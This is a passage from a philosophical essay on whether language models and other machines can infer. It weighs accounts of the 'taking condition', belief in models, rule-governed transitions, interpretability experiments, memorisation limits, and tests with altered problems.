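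In *Comments on Boghossian*, Broome (2012) argues that to follow a rule is to act on a disposition to do something and for it to seem right relative to that rule. If you pick 125 when asked for a random number, it does not seem right in the way it does as the answer to 68 + 57. Seeming right involves being open to correction, so you would stop regarding the answer as right if you checked it and it no longer seemed so. Broome argues that someone who reasons in this way implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion. They need not think that they have a *reason* to believe the conclusion, just as a person who avoids the lines on a pavement for fun need not see any reason to avoid them.

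Broome's account has the advantage that one could look for such a disposition in a child or a machine. Hlobil objects that seeming right is too weak a requirement. People can rationally believe that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal even though they seem unequal, but they cannot rationally draw a conclusion while judging that the step to it is bad.

### Giving up the condition

Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, argues that the regress is a reason to drop the taking condition. Suppose some state in the reasoner, conscious or not, registers that the premises support the conclusion. If its content is general, the reasoner must work out that the present case falls under it. If its content is specific to this one inference, the reasoner needs a way to produce such states for the endless variety of inferences a person can make, which seems to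 require inferring them from something general. Either way, one inference depends on another. A defender can reply, as Boghossian does, that some states guide thought without any further taking. But then some rational transitions need no taking, and Wright sees no reason why ordinary inferences could not be among them.

Wright acknowledges that one could still reserve the word "inference" for transitions that meet the condition. Wright himself proposes that a thinker infers q from p when they accept q for the reason that they accept p. He compares this with ordinary action. A woman who wants a beer, and believes there is some in the fridge, walks to the kitchen. Her belief and desire are her reasons for going, and she doesn't also need to think that they are good reasons. Wright admits that he has no analysis of what it is to act for a reason. He also finds it hard to say what makes a habitual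 fallacy, such as concluding that the streets are dry because it did not rain, an inference.

If the condition is false, its plausibility is puzzling. Hlobil traces its appeal to the absurdity of saying "It rained, therefore the streets are wet, but that is not a good inference". Someone who did not take the rain to support the conclusion should be able to say this without strain. He proposes that every theory of inference should be required to explain why inferring something while judging the inference to be bad is either impossible or seriously irrational. He concludes that the accounts of Boghossian, Broome and Wright all fail to meet this requirement, and he offers no explanation of his own.

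McHugh and Way reply that the absurdity can be explained without any taking. It is just as absurd to say "The streets are wet, but I have no reason to believe it". Yet believing something cannot require a further belief that one has a reason for it, because that belief would require another, and so on forever. The absurdity shows that anyone who infers is committed to the claim that the premises support the conclusion, and is irrational if they think otherwise, but not that a thought about support led them to the conclusion. McHugh and Way accept that a reasoner *treats* the premises as support, in the way that a driver who slows down before a bend treats the road as dangerous, perhaps without any thought about danger.

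The condition also seems to get some everyday cases wrong. In an example from Siegel's *Inference without Reckoning*, you are waiting at the post office while the clerk serves another customer, and it strikes you that the clerk is kind. You are responding to what she says, her tone of voice, her expression and how she handles the packages, but you couldn't identify these cues if asked. Siegel counts this as an inference because how well founded your judgement is depends on how well the cues indicate kindness.

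A defender might say that you unconsciously took something to support your judgement. Siegel answers that the thought "something about her shows that she is kind" is too vague to explain why you reached this conclusion, since you responded to particular cues. An unconscious thought about those cues would fit the case better, but it is hard to see what it would add to the fact that you responded to them.

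Boghossian's other option is to treat sudden judgements as intuitions caused by earlier experience, rather than as inferences. Smithies tests this with someone who goes to bed wondering how a friend will react to a forecast of rain, and wakes up knowing that the friend will cancel their bike ride. They know this only if they also know the forecast and what the friend is like. Calling the judgement an intuition with a causal history does not explain this dependence. Smithies also mentions toddlers who hear the front door open and say "Dada!" They seem to know who is there, and inference is the obvious explanation, but they presumably have no concept of support. Boghossian suggests that children may acquire one at about three or four, when they learn to distinguish appearance from reality.

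Without the taking condition, something else has to distinguish the depressive from a reasoner. Smithies suggests that the man already believes the world is full of suffering and that his good mood only brings this belief to mind. The taking condition doesn't solve the problem anyway. The depressive could take his fun to support the conclusion about suffering, and this could set off a further chain of association that ends in his believing it. His taking would then have caused the belief in the wrong way, and the condition doesn't specify the right way, as Boghossian concedes. Siegel makes a suggestion that is more useful in practice, which is that inference responds to information that could be true or false, whereas association responds to the concepts involved. For someone who associates salt with pepper, any thought about salt may bring on any thought about pepper.

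The philosopher Shea suggests that the missing element may be a feeling that a step of thought is reliable or unreliable. If so, a system could monitor the step without explicitly believing that the premises support the conclusion.

The regress and the everyday cases together make it hard to maintain that all inference meets the taking condition. The condition still describes careful argument well, since people arguing carefully do ask whether their premises support their conclusion, and McHugh and Way do not dispute that. A machine that fails the condition may therefore still infer as toddlers do, though it would not be reasoning as a person does when checking a proof.

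### Systems without beliefs

A quicker argument against machine inference starts from Boghossian's claim that inference is reasoning with beliefs. If machines have no beliefs, then they cannot infer anything, however good their answers are. The argument is valid, but both premises are open to question.

Wright points out that people also infer from suppositions, and even from claims they think are false, as when they assume something to refute it. So the premises of an inference need not be beliefs, although supposing something may require a mind that has beliefs. Stich also rejects the principle that only beliefs take part in inference.

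Whether language models have beliefs is unsettled. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that belief requires both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet five conditions philosophers have proposed for representation: internal states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They are much less sure whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of goals. Behaviour in games is some evidence that they are, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not consider it decisive. They also note that questions about representation mainly concern the language model, while questions about action mainly concern the chatbot that developers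 build on it, so the two requirements for belief may have to be met at different levels of the system.

Other philosophers use different tests. Goldstein and Levinstein mention Cappelen and Dever, who argue directly from a model's ability to answer questions and make suggestions to its having beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), instead set four conditions that an internal state should meet before we call it belief-like:

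- Accuracy: it should generally get right what the model can be expected to know.
- Coherence: it should not, for example, mark both a statement and its negation as true.
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way across subjects, so that one kind of state marks truths about cities and truths about chemistry.
- Use: the model's behaviour should depend on it.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) shows why accuracy alone is not enough to establish that a probe tracks a model's beliefs. Probes are simple classifiers trained to read a feature of the world off a network's activations. Probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones did well on statements like those in their training, but failed on simple negations. A probe that accepts both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" has not found what the model believes, and may instead have found whether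 the words go together. The paper also criticises a method that trains a probe to give opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, because many features other than truth satisfy that requirement.

A probe can fail even when the model has a suitable state, because the probe may have picked out the wrong one. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) gives some support to this explanation. It found that probes trained only on affirmative statements mix a general truth signal with one that reverses under negation. Once the two were separated, the general signal carried over to negated statements. This strengthens the case for coherence and uniformity, but showing use requires a separate test of whether changing the state changes the model's answers accordingly. The argument from lack of belief is therefore currently inconclusive for language models. It is much stronger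 against FGN, the weather model, which has no obvious candidate for an attitude of accepting or rejecting a claim.

### Reasons given on request

A chatbot can usually say why its premises support its conclusion, but that may not be enough to satisfy the taking condition. Wright reports that Boghossian considered a similar proposal for people, on which a transition is an inference if the thinker would give the premises as reasons when asked. Boghossian objected that the premises must actually produce the conclusion, and what someone would say afterwards cannot make that true. Wright agrees, but thinks a person's own account is often very good evidence of their reasons.

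The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed how misleading that evidence can be in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but 12% of shoppers chose the leftmost pair, 17% the second, 31% the third and 40% the rightmost. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it had influenced them.

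Another of their experiments is closer to the case of the depressive. Some people memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon", then named a detergent. They were more likely to say "Tide" than people who had not learned those words. Across a set of such cues, learning the pairs raised the share giving the expected answer from about 10% to 20%. When asked why they had thought of Tide, they said it was the best-known brand, their mother used it or they liked the box. An association had helped produce the answer, and they gave a reason that would have made sense of it.

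Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their responses by working out what would plausibly cause them, and are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Their experiments involve influences that nobody would offer as a reason, so they are weaker evidence about someone who works through an argument on paper. But they show that people can fluently justify a conclusion they reached in some other way. A language model can also compose a justification from the question and its own answer. It is a separate empirical question whether the reasoning it writes *before* answering is more reliable.

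A better test is to change one of the reasons. If a system says it recommends a route because the bridge is open, it should reconsider when it learns the bridge is closed. If it recommends the same route with a new justification, the open bridge was probably not its reason. This tests whether the premise affects the conclusion, which Wright and Boghossian both require, but not whether the system takes the premise to support the conclusion.

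### What the ten-town system would have to add

The position system from the ten towns example gives 36 correct answers to questions it was not taught, but nothing in it represents one fact as supporting another. To meet the taking condition, it would need to keep the nine original facts as premises, as well as the positions it worked out from them. It would also need a record that "A is west of C" follows from "A is west of B" and "B is west of C". That record would have to help produce the answer, so that if an experimenter deleted it and left the positions alone, the system would stop concluding that A is west of C. Like the shoppers' explanations, a record that the program only printed beside an answer would not help produce the answer.

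Some of this is easy to build. In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a "truth maintenance system", a program that stores the reasons for each of its beliefs and revises the beliefs when those reasons fail. It would be natural to say that such a program treats some statements as supporting others, but given McHugh and Way's distinction, one could deny that it *represents* them as doing so, since a link between two entries may only be an instruction about what to delete. The denial would be less convincing if the program could use the same notion of support for other tasks, such as rejecting a bad argument about the towns or identifying the missing fact that would repair it. The designers would also have to let the stored reasons guide the program's answers directly, because a program that had to infer what to do with each one would be in the Tortoise's position.

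Broome's account requires less. The system would have to check its answers against its rule and withdraw those that no longer seem right. For Wright, the system would have to accept the nine facts, and they would have to be its reasons for its answers. A system whose programmer typed in the positions could not meet Wright's requirement, because the nine facts play no part in its answers.

None of these additions would satisfy Boghossian, who also requires an aim and enough control for the system to be responsible for its reasoning. Smithies objects that the appeal to responsibility would wrongly imply that toddlers don't act for reasons, since nobody blames them for their actions. On his view, responsibility requires the ability to reflect on one's reasons, but a creature can infer without that ability.

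All these additions could leave the system's 36 answers unchanged, so no test of accuracy can show whether a system meets the taking condition. Philosophers who think the condition is the wrong requirement look instead at how the system computes its answers. Some of them count a bare inferential transition as reasoning. This is a rule-governed step between sentence-like representations, and the system need not be aware of the rule.

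## Standards set by the kind of computation

Someone who hears "Curiosity killed the" will probably think "cat". Someone who believes that it rained, and that if it rained the streets are wet, will probably conclude that the streets are wet. Both steps are quick, and neither requires the thinker to consider whether one thought supports the next. But some philosophers count only the second as inference, because of the kind of process that produces it. If they are right, a machine could infer without meeting the taking condition, and we could find out whether it infers by studying how it works.

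### Steps that depend on their subject matter

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, classifies computational steps by why they tend to be right. He calls a step "faithful" to content if true inputs guarantee a true output or make one likely. A step is content-specific if it is faithful only because of what its particular inputs and outputs are about. For example, a network that labels photographs goes from some patterns of pixels to "train" and from others to "cherry". Each link is reliable because its patterns usually come from photographs of that object, and the link for trains doesn't help the network label cherries. Millière and Buckner also class a language model's learned step from "Curiosity killed the" to "cat" as content-specific.

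Modus ponens is not content-specific. It works the same way, and is faithful for the same reason, whether the subject is rain or tax. In Shea's example, all sparrows fly and Abe is a sparrow, so Abe flies. Someone who had never heard of sparrows could draw that conclusion. Shea adds that a general procedure need not use variables like p and x. A program that plays video games can use one measure of similarity to compare the present screen with every screen it remembers, and that comparison is also non-content-specific.

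The distinction only works at the right level of description. Every network multiplies and adds in the same way whatever its input, so all networks would count as general at the level of arithmetic. Shea applies the distinction to the patterns of activation that represent things like trains.

Shea thinks neither kind of step is better overall. Content-specific steps take a lot of training but then give fast answers. However, the number of links they require can become unmanageably large. If the right response depends on the last ten inputs, and each input has two possible values, the system needs links for 1,024 sequences. A system that stores its inputs and applies one procedure to them avoids this, but has to do more computation for each answer. Shea thinks human concepts are useful because they work with both kinds of step. We can recognise a sparrow through content-specific steps, then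 use a more general procedure to reason about sparrows.

Shea presents this as a distinction between styles of computation. It would be very lenient as a definition of inference, since a pocket calculator would qualify.

### Bare inferential transitions

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, set a stricter standard. They count a step from one representation to another as a bare inferential transition if it meets three conditions:

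1. Both representations are discursive, which means that they are built from constituents, as sentences are.
2. The system's architecture contains a rule that leads from the first to the second because of their structure.
3. No other factor is responsible for the step.

The first condition separates sentences from pictures, because pictures have parts but no constituents. "Bananas are often yellow" divides into words, and a piece such as "nas a" is not a meaningful part of it. A picture of a banana can be cut anywhere, and every piece still shows some of the scene.

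As an example of the second condition, suppose a mind goes from thoughts like "Bertha is a brown cow" to thoughts like "Bertha is a cow". The rule is built into its architecture if this happens whenever a thought has the right structure, unless something goes wrong. The mind doesn't have to store the rule as a statement, which avoids Carroll's regress, where each rule has to be added as another premise. The rule may be a bad one. This one would also lead from "Bertha is a toy cow" to "Bertha is a cow". But it must be a logical rule, which depends on the structure of thoughts and not on what they are about. A machine wired to go from "It is raining" to "The streets are wet" follows a rule without inferring anything. To infer, it would also have to represent "If it is raining, the streets are wet" and then apply modus ponens.

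The third condition excludes lucky accidents, such as when someone thinks "p" and "if p, then q" but arrives at "q" only because of an old association.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also offer a test that separates inferences from associations by whether evidence can stop them. If you learn that bananas are really red and that you have been the victim of an elaborate prank, you will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. But someone who associates two unrelated thoughts will keep doing so after realising they are unrelated. The association weakens through extinction, when one thought keeps occurring without the other, or through counterconditioning, when experience attaches an opposite feeling to that thought.

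They cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues as evidence that people make such inferences without awareness. Subjects saw a sentence of the form "If p then q" for 2.5 seconds, then p for a twentieth of a second, masked so that they did not consciously see it. The hidden p made q easier to process, but a hidden q did not make p easier to process. A simple association between p and q should have worked in both directions, so this is fairly good evidence for a step that follows logical form.

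However, the test does not classify every case as an inference or an association. An innate fear of spiders might not respond to argument or extinction, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would call it neither. They also deny that the rule-governed steps of early vision are inferences.

They insist that inference follow logical rules, which makes it hard to account for Johnson-Laird's problems about objects on a table. "Left of" is transitive, but this is a fact about that relation and not a rule of logic. If Ann likes Ben and Ben likes Carl, it doesn't follow that Ann likes Carl. So either people who solve the problems represent the transitivity of "left of" as a further premise, or they read the answer off an imagined layout, which by this standard isn't inference. Johnson-Laird's results count against the first option, and the second is hard to accept because these people are solving a reasoning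 problem.

### Similarity and maps

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks that these standards exclude too many animals. He proposes a minimum standard for inference that requires neither sentence-like representations nor logical rules. Under this standard, an animal can infer what to do by judging that its situation is like ones it has met before. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) retells his example of lions that have learned to hunt giraffes. Lions usually leave giraffes alone because a giraffe's kick can kill, but these lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness who misjudges the depth of the sand and gets kicked has still made an inference, though a bad one.

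Buckner treats inference as a refined form of association, distinguished by its flexibility. The lioness in his example responds to the same animal differently in different surroundings because of what she has learned about those surroundings. It is hard to say how much flexibility inference requires, since an image classifier can also learn to label a giraffe on sand differently from a giraffe on grass. Buckner has some reason to exclude the classifier, because his account mainly concerns the choice of actions, but a robot that acted on the classifier's labels would be harder to exclude.

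Maps are a more structured alternative to sentences. A town plan is like a picture in that any piece of it represents part of the town, but its symbols are like words, since the same cross can mark a church anywhere. Elisabeth Camp argues in *Thinking with Maps* (2007) that this is enough structure for systematic thought, because a thinker can rearrange the symbols to represent new situations. Maps have an advantage over sentences because moving one symbol updates its relations to all the others at once. But maps are much worse than sentences at expressing generalisations, or alternatives such as "the church is in one village or the other".

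Michael Rescorla accepts that animals may think with maps but denies that maps have the logical form of sentences. A blank spot on a map that marks churches indicates that there is no church there, but a list of sentences about a town can leave out a church without implying that there isn't one. Rescorla concludes that putting a symbol on a map is not the same as applying a predicate to an object. If deduction depends on the logical form that sentences have, maps cannot support it.

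But Rescorla also argues that thinking with maps can be rational. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus is said to have described a dog that chased its prey to a meeting of three paths. It sniffed two of them, found no scent, and ran down the third without sniffing. The dog seems to have reasoned "this way, that way or the other; not this or that; so the other". Rescorla suggests that it could instead have adjusted the probabilities of places on a mental map. Suppose the three paths start out equally likely, and the dog fails to detect one scent in ten. After it finds nothing on two paths, the probability of the third is 1/(1 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 83%. This is inference in the statistical sense. Whether it is also inference in the ordinary sense depends on whether ordinary inference requires logical form, and Buckner and defenders of bare inferential transitions disagree about that.

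### Verdicts on the ten towns

The three ten-town systems, which tried to extend nine facts about neighbours to all 45 pairs, show how far apart these standards are.

| System | Non-content-specific? | Bare inferential transition? | Buckner's lower bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of nine facts | No, each answer depends on its own entry | No, it reaches nothing new | No, it only guesses about new pairs |
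| Scorer | Yes, it tallies every town in the same way | No, comparing tallies is not a logical rule | Doubtful, a town's score is the same in every comparison |
| Position system | Yes, one comparison serves any two towns | No, comparing positions is not a logical rule | Probably, it uses a simple map to answer new questions |

The scorer passes Shea's test even though it has no information about the order of the eight middle towns, so a general procedure can still be a poor one. The position system's procedure also has limited generality, because it works for any towns but only for relations that put things in a line.

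None of the three makes a bare inferential transition, but another program could. It would store the nine facts as sentences, and also the general statement that if x is west of y and y is west of z, then x is west of z. It could then reach "A is west of J" by applying that statement eight times. It would give the same 36 new answers as the position system, but by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard, only this program would be inferring.

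When town E moved to the western end of the line, the position system had to change only one number. The sentence program would have to delete "D is west of E", add "E is west of A" and "D is west of F", and withdraw any stored conclusions that depended on the deleted sentence. Camp makes this point about maps. If we care about reasoning because it lets a system keep track of a changing world, it would be strange to credit the sentence program with reasoning and deny it to the position system.

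### A network that learned to trace assignments

We can read the workings of these small programs directly. For a trained network, researchers have to find out what kind of step it takes. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did this with a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. They trained it on short programs such as this one:

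```
k = 2
j = k
b = j
w = j
#w:
```

The last line is a query for the value of w, which the network can find by going from w to j, j to k, and k to 2. The line about b is a distraction. The real programs had 17 lines, and the answer was between one and four steps away. The network trained on 450,000 of them, and the researchers kept 49,000 others for testing.

The network first learned only to answer with a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the network had started to favour numbers on the first two lines. This shortcut often worked because the program generator tended to put the starting number of a long chain near the top. Much later in training, accuracy jumped again and finally exceeded 99.9% on the test programs.

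High accuracy alone would not show that the network traced the chain, so the researchers copied a program, changed the starting number in the copy, and ran the network on both versions. They transplanted activations from the second run into the first, one location at a time. If the answer changed to the new number, the activations at that location had been carrying the number towards the answer. In programs where the shortcut would have failed, the number moved along the chain from line to line through the middle layers. One attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text) helped with both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reused a procedure.

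The researchers also found small parts of the activations that seemed to encode numbers and variable names. Swapping only the part for numbers had the predicted effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the part for names did so 87%.

Millière and Buckner call this a clear case of non-content-specific computation. Millière worked on both papers. The interventions support that description, because the procedure depends on how the lines connect and not on which letters or digits they contain. It is less clear whether the steps are bare inferential transitions. The rule might qualify, since replacing a term with its equal is usually considered part of logic, but the network's activations would also need constituents like those of a sentence.

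The experiment supports only limited conclusions. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network can trace chains of any depth, but they tested it on chains of at most four steps, and in the four-step programs their interventions traced the number only partway along the chain. The network also kept using its shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it usually sent that number straight to the end, and it used the longer procedure when the shortcut would have given the wrong answer.

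### A circuit for syllogisms

Wu's network was trained only on these programs. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for a general procedure in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019 trained on ordinary text. They gave it incomplete syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and counted it as successful if it gave C a higher probability than B.

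Researchers transplanted activations and found a circuit, a set of components that together produce the behaviour. Early on, the model favours B because "All A are B" has already appeared. Some attention heads detect that B occurs in both premises, and another head suppresses it. Further heads carry C to the end. Performance fell when the researchers disabled the circuit by replacing its outputs with averages, and recovered when they kept the circuit and disabled all the other heads. The circuit also continued to work when they changed letters to numbers and "All A are B" to "Each A is B".

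This procedure is largely independent of content, but it isn't obviously logical. "All A are B" is one of the premises, so it follows from them. The experiment therefore tests whether the model prefers a new conclusion to a repeated premise, not whether it can tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. Suppressing a repeated term is also not a rule of logic. Accuracy across the 15 valid forms of syllogism tested ranged from 4% to 84%.

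When the syllogisms contained real words, the circuit was still necessary, but it was enough by itself only when the premises were true. When they were false, as in "All people are blond", the circuit alone could not restore the model's original performance. Replacing the first term, such as "pilots", should make no logical difference. With letters, this had almost no effect on the model's average preference for the right answer, but with words it weakened the preference considerably. Kim and colleagues conclude that world knowledge in other attention heads interferes with the circuit. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the effect varied widely from one syllogism to another and the researchers did not trace it to particular pieces of knowledge.

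People's judgements about syllogisms also shift with what they believe, so interference alone does not disqualify the model. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow another system to disrupt a built-in rule, but say that a rule is not built in if the thinker's beliefs can switch it off. This distinction is hard to apply to GPT-2 because there is no agreed way to tell which of its attention heads belong to a separate system.

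### Whether language models only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. They adapt a test from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, which holds that a step of thought is probably associative if it can be changed directly only by extinction or counterconditioning, and not by rational means. They consider four ways to change what a language model does and claim that none is both direct and rational.

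- **More training on text.** A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". If it then trains on the whole of Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, the link fades. They call this extinction.
- **Training on human ratings.** If raters give low scores to replies like "that's a stupid question", the model stops producing them. They call this counterconditioning.
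- **Changing settings.** One setting controls how randomly the program picks the next word. They compare changing it to putting electrodes in someone's brain, which alters thoughts without acting on any particular step between them.
- **Chatting.** A user can tell the model that it is wrong and say why, and the model may change its answer. They deny that this is rational change, because acting for a reason requires a belief. They hold that a model's beliefs would be stored in its weights, which stay fixed during a conversation.

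They admit that chatting is the difficult case. A model that sees 1 paired with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 can work out that 4 goes with 9, and they grant that this does not look much like associative learning.

However, the way trainers change a step doesn't settle how the step works. Wu's network learned its procedure through the same sort of gradual weight adjustment that Gottlieb and colleagues compare to extinction, so by their test its steps are probably associative. But the network traces chains by a procedure that applies to any letters and digits, and their own definition of an associative link excludes intervening formal rules. They also cite evidence that transformers do not bind variables to values, but Wu's transformer does. Wu's network is not a language model, so it doesn't show that language models infer, but it does show that a rule-governed step can count as an association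 under their test.

Gottlieb and colleagues' treatment of chatting is also open to challenge. They count passing judgements as thoughts, along with lasting beliefs. Even if lasting beliefs must be in the weights, a passing judgement could be in the activations, which change with every message. Suppose a user tells a model that all the bananas in a story are red, and it stops concluding that a banana in the story is yellow. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take this kind of change in a person as a sign of inference. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that the model keeps nothing once the conversation ends. But people with severe amnesia can follow an argument that they will soon forget, and we don't conclude that they were only associating.

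None of this proves that a language model's response to a correction is an inference, since a learned association between kinds of text could produce the same reply. But it does mean we have to ask whether particular steps are inferences, not whether language models as a class make them. Wu's network used a shortcut for some programs and traced the chain for others, and its correct answers looked the same in both cases.

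## What it means to call a process pattern matching

Critics of language models often say that they match patterns instead of reasoning. Taken broadly, the phrase excludes nothing. Modus ponens applies to any thoughts with the pattern "p" and "if p, then q", and Wu's network traced its chains by responding to the pattern of variables across the lines of a program. The criticism has force only when it means something narrower, and people use it for at least four different claims:

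- Lookup: the system stored the answer earlier and now retrieves it.
- Interpolation: the system works out an answer from the answers to similar examples in its training.
- Association: one word or idea brings up another because the two have often occurred together, whatever the relation between them.
- Response to the whole content: the system responds to everything a problem mentions, and not only to its logical or causal form.

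All four could be true of the same system on different questions, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

### Looking up stored answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers list every sequence of sentences that two people could type in that time, and keep those in which at least one party always makes sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the sequences that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the sequences that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth. If the programmers have done their work well, the machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type.

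Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it and put it in the list. He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they stop being evidence of his skill once we learn his method. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

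Block does not say what the right process is. He allows that Martians with a psychology very different from ours could be intelligent, and admits that he can't say much about the "richness" of processing that his machine lacks. His argument therefore rules out one process without showing that every other process is intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, rejects even that conclusion, arguing that what matters is the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

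The list would have to be enormous. Suppose that a conversation is 500 words long and that each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000:

```
number of strings = 10,000^500 = (10^4)^500 = 10^2000
```

Most of these strings are gibberish, so the programmers could leave them out. Block does this in his own estimate. He starts from 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation, which gives 10^1500 strings. The programmers could also store only one reply to each remark, so that the possibilities multiply only on the judge's turns. If the judge types half of the 500 words, this reduces the number of strings from 10^2000 to 10^1000. Both estimates still far exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 10^80.

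Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about what intelligence is. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that the machine is logically possible but thinks the objection loses its force under a very weak assumption about what can physically exist. (In the Turing test, a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.) The storage Block's machine needs grows exponentially with the conversation's length, so anyone who rules out exponential storage also rules out memorisation. *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (Shieber 2015) calculates from the physical limits on storing and moving information that a memorising machine could pass a test of only a few seconds. Shieber claims only that Block's argument fails to discredit the test, not that passing it proves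 intelligence. But if a real machine can converse sensibly for an hour on any subject, we know without looking inside that it isn't reading from a complete list.

### How much a language model can memorise

A language model could still have memorised the answers to many particular questions. To measure how much such models can memorise, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small ones on random strings. Random strings have no regularities to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorising them. The researchers trained models on more and more strings until the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to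 Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits in its own experiments. The figure depends on the set-up, but all three estimates are at most a few bits per parameter.

A random 500-word string from the 10,000-word vocabulary contains about 6,640 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store about 540 million of the 10^2000 possible strings. Morris and colleagues list capacities for networks with at most seven million parameters, so this is a large extrapolation. But even if the true capacity were a million times higher, the model could not store every string.

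The limit also rules out memorising most of a normal training set. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At their rate, it could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, around a two-thousandth of that, and text can't be compressed nearly enough to make up the difference. But 3.6 gigabytes is easily enough to hold famous puzzles and their solutions.

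A model's ability to produce a particular answer doesn't show that it looked the answer up. Morris and colleagues point out that a model that correctly writes out 2^100 may have seen the number before or may have calculated it. They therefore compare the model with a reference model, which for ordinary text is a larger one trained on much more data. If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2^-60 and the tested model gives it 2^-20, the tested model can encode the passage in 40 fewer bits, which count as "unintended memorization". If both models predict the passage equally well, the count is zero, because general knowledge was enough to predict it.

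When trained on real text, the models memorised it until they reached capacity. With more training data than that, they stored fewer details of particular passages and learned more reusable patterns. So the same kind of model can memorise or generalise depending on how much data it has to fit. Knowing that a model memorises some text is therefore little evidence of how it reached a given answer.

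A system that looks up a conclusion does not infer it. If a system retrieves "A is west of J" from a table of all 45 answers about the ten towns, it infers nothing, even if a programmer inferred that entry earlier. But a system can look up premises and still infer a conclusion from them, and inference usually requires looking up premises. For example, the woman who concludes that the streets are wet has to remember that it rained.

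### Interpolating between examples

Language models produce text that is not in their training data. Millière and Buckner therefore describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who accepts this but says that models interpolate, meaning that they succeed on cases similar enough to their training examples but do not reliably extrapolate to other cases.

This claim needs a measure of similarity. If a network has learned the height of a curve at every whole number from 0 to 10, then it interpolates at 5.5 and extrapolates at 20, because numbers have an obvious distance between them, which questions lack. "A is west of J" differs by one letter from "A is west of B", which the ten-town systems were taught. It is therefore very close to the training examples in spelling, but it is far from them in geography, since the towns in every taught pair are one step apart and A and J are nine steps apart. Neither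 measure is wrong. The result can be surprising even for images, where distance is easier to define. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) counts a new case as interpolation only if it is a weighted average of training cases. By that definition, almost every new case is extrapolation when each case consists of more than about a hundred numbers.

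A system can interpolate in this sense and still make inferences, because interpolation describes how a question relates to the training data, not how the system answers it. Wu's test programs came from the same generator as the training programs, so by most measures the network was interpolating, but experiments on its activations showed that it used a general procedure to trace variables from line to line.

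A critic may instead mean that the system works by blending the stored answers to its nearest examples. This can be tested if the critic says in advance which examples count as near. If the critic is right, accuracy should fall as questions get further from the examples, and wrong answers should resemble the answers to nearby questions. For example, the answer to a well-known trick question is that a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers weigh the same. If someone changes the question to two kilograms of feathers, a system that blends nearby answers will tend to say that they still weigh the same.

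Whether blending counts as inference depends on the standard. Blending is not a bare inferential transition, because no logical rule produces the answer. Buckner would count some blending as inference, since the lioness in his example infers that a giraffe is safe to attack from its similarity to giraffes she has seen before.

### Altered problems and new ones

The feathers question is an altered problem, which researchers use to test whether success depends on familiarity. The best-known set, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, turns school arithmetic problems from a standard test into templates whose names and numbers can be changed. Models did worse when only the numbers changed. The researchers also added irrelevant details, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five, and accuracy fell by as much as 65%.

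These results describe the models of 2024. Later models cope well with at least some altered problems. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, wrote everyday problems, including pairs that differed by a single word. Two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, got 90% and 87% right, whereas people got 71%. This shows that changing a word or two doesn't defeat language models in general, although the problems were not arithmetic and so don't repeat the test in *GSM-Symbolic*.

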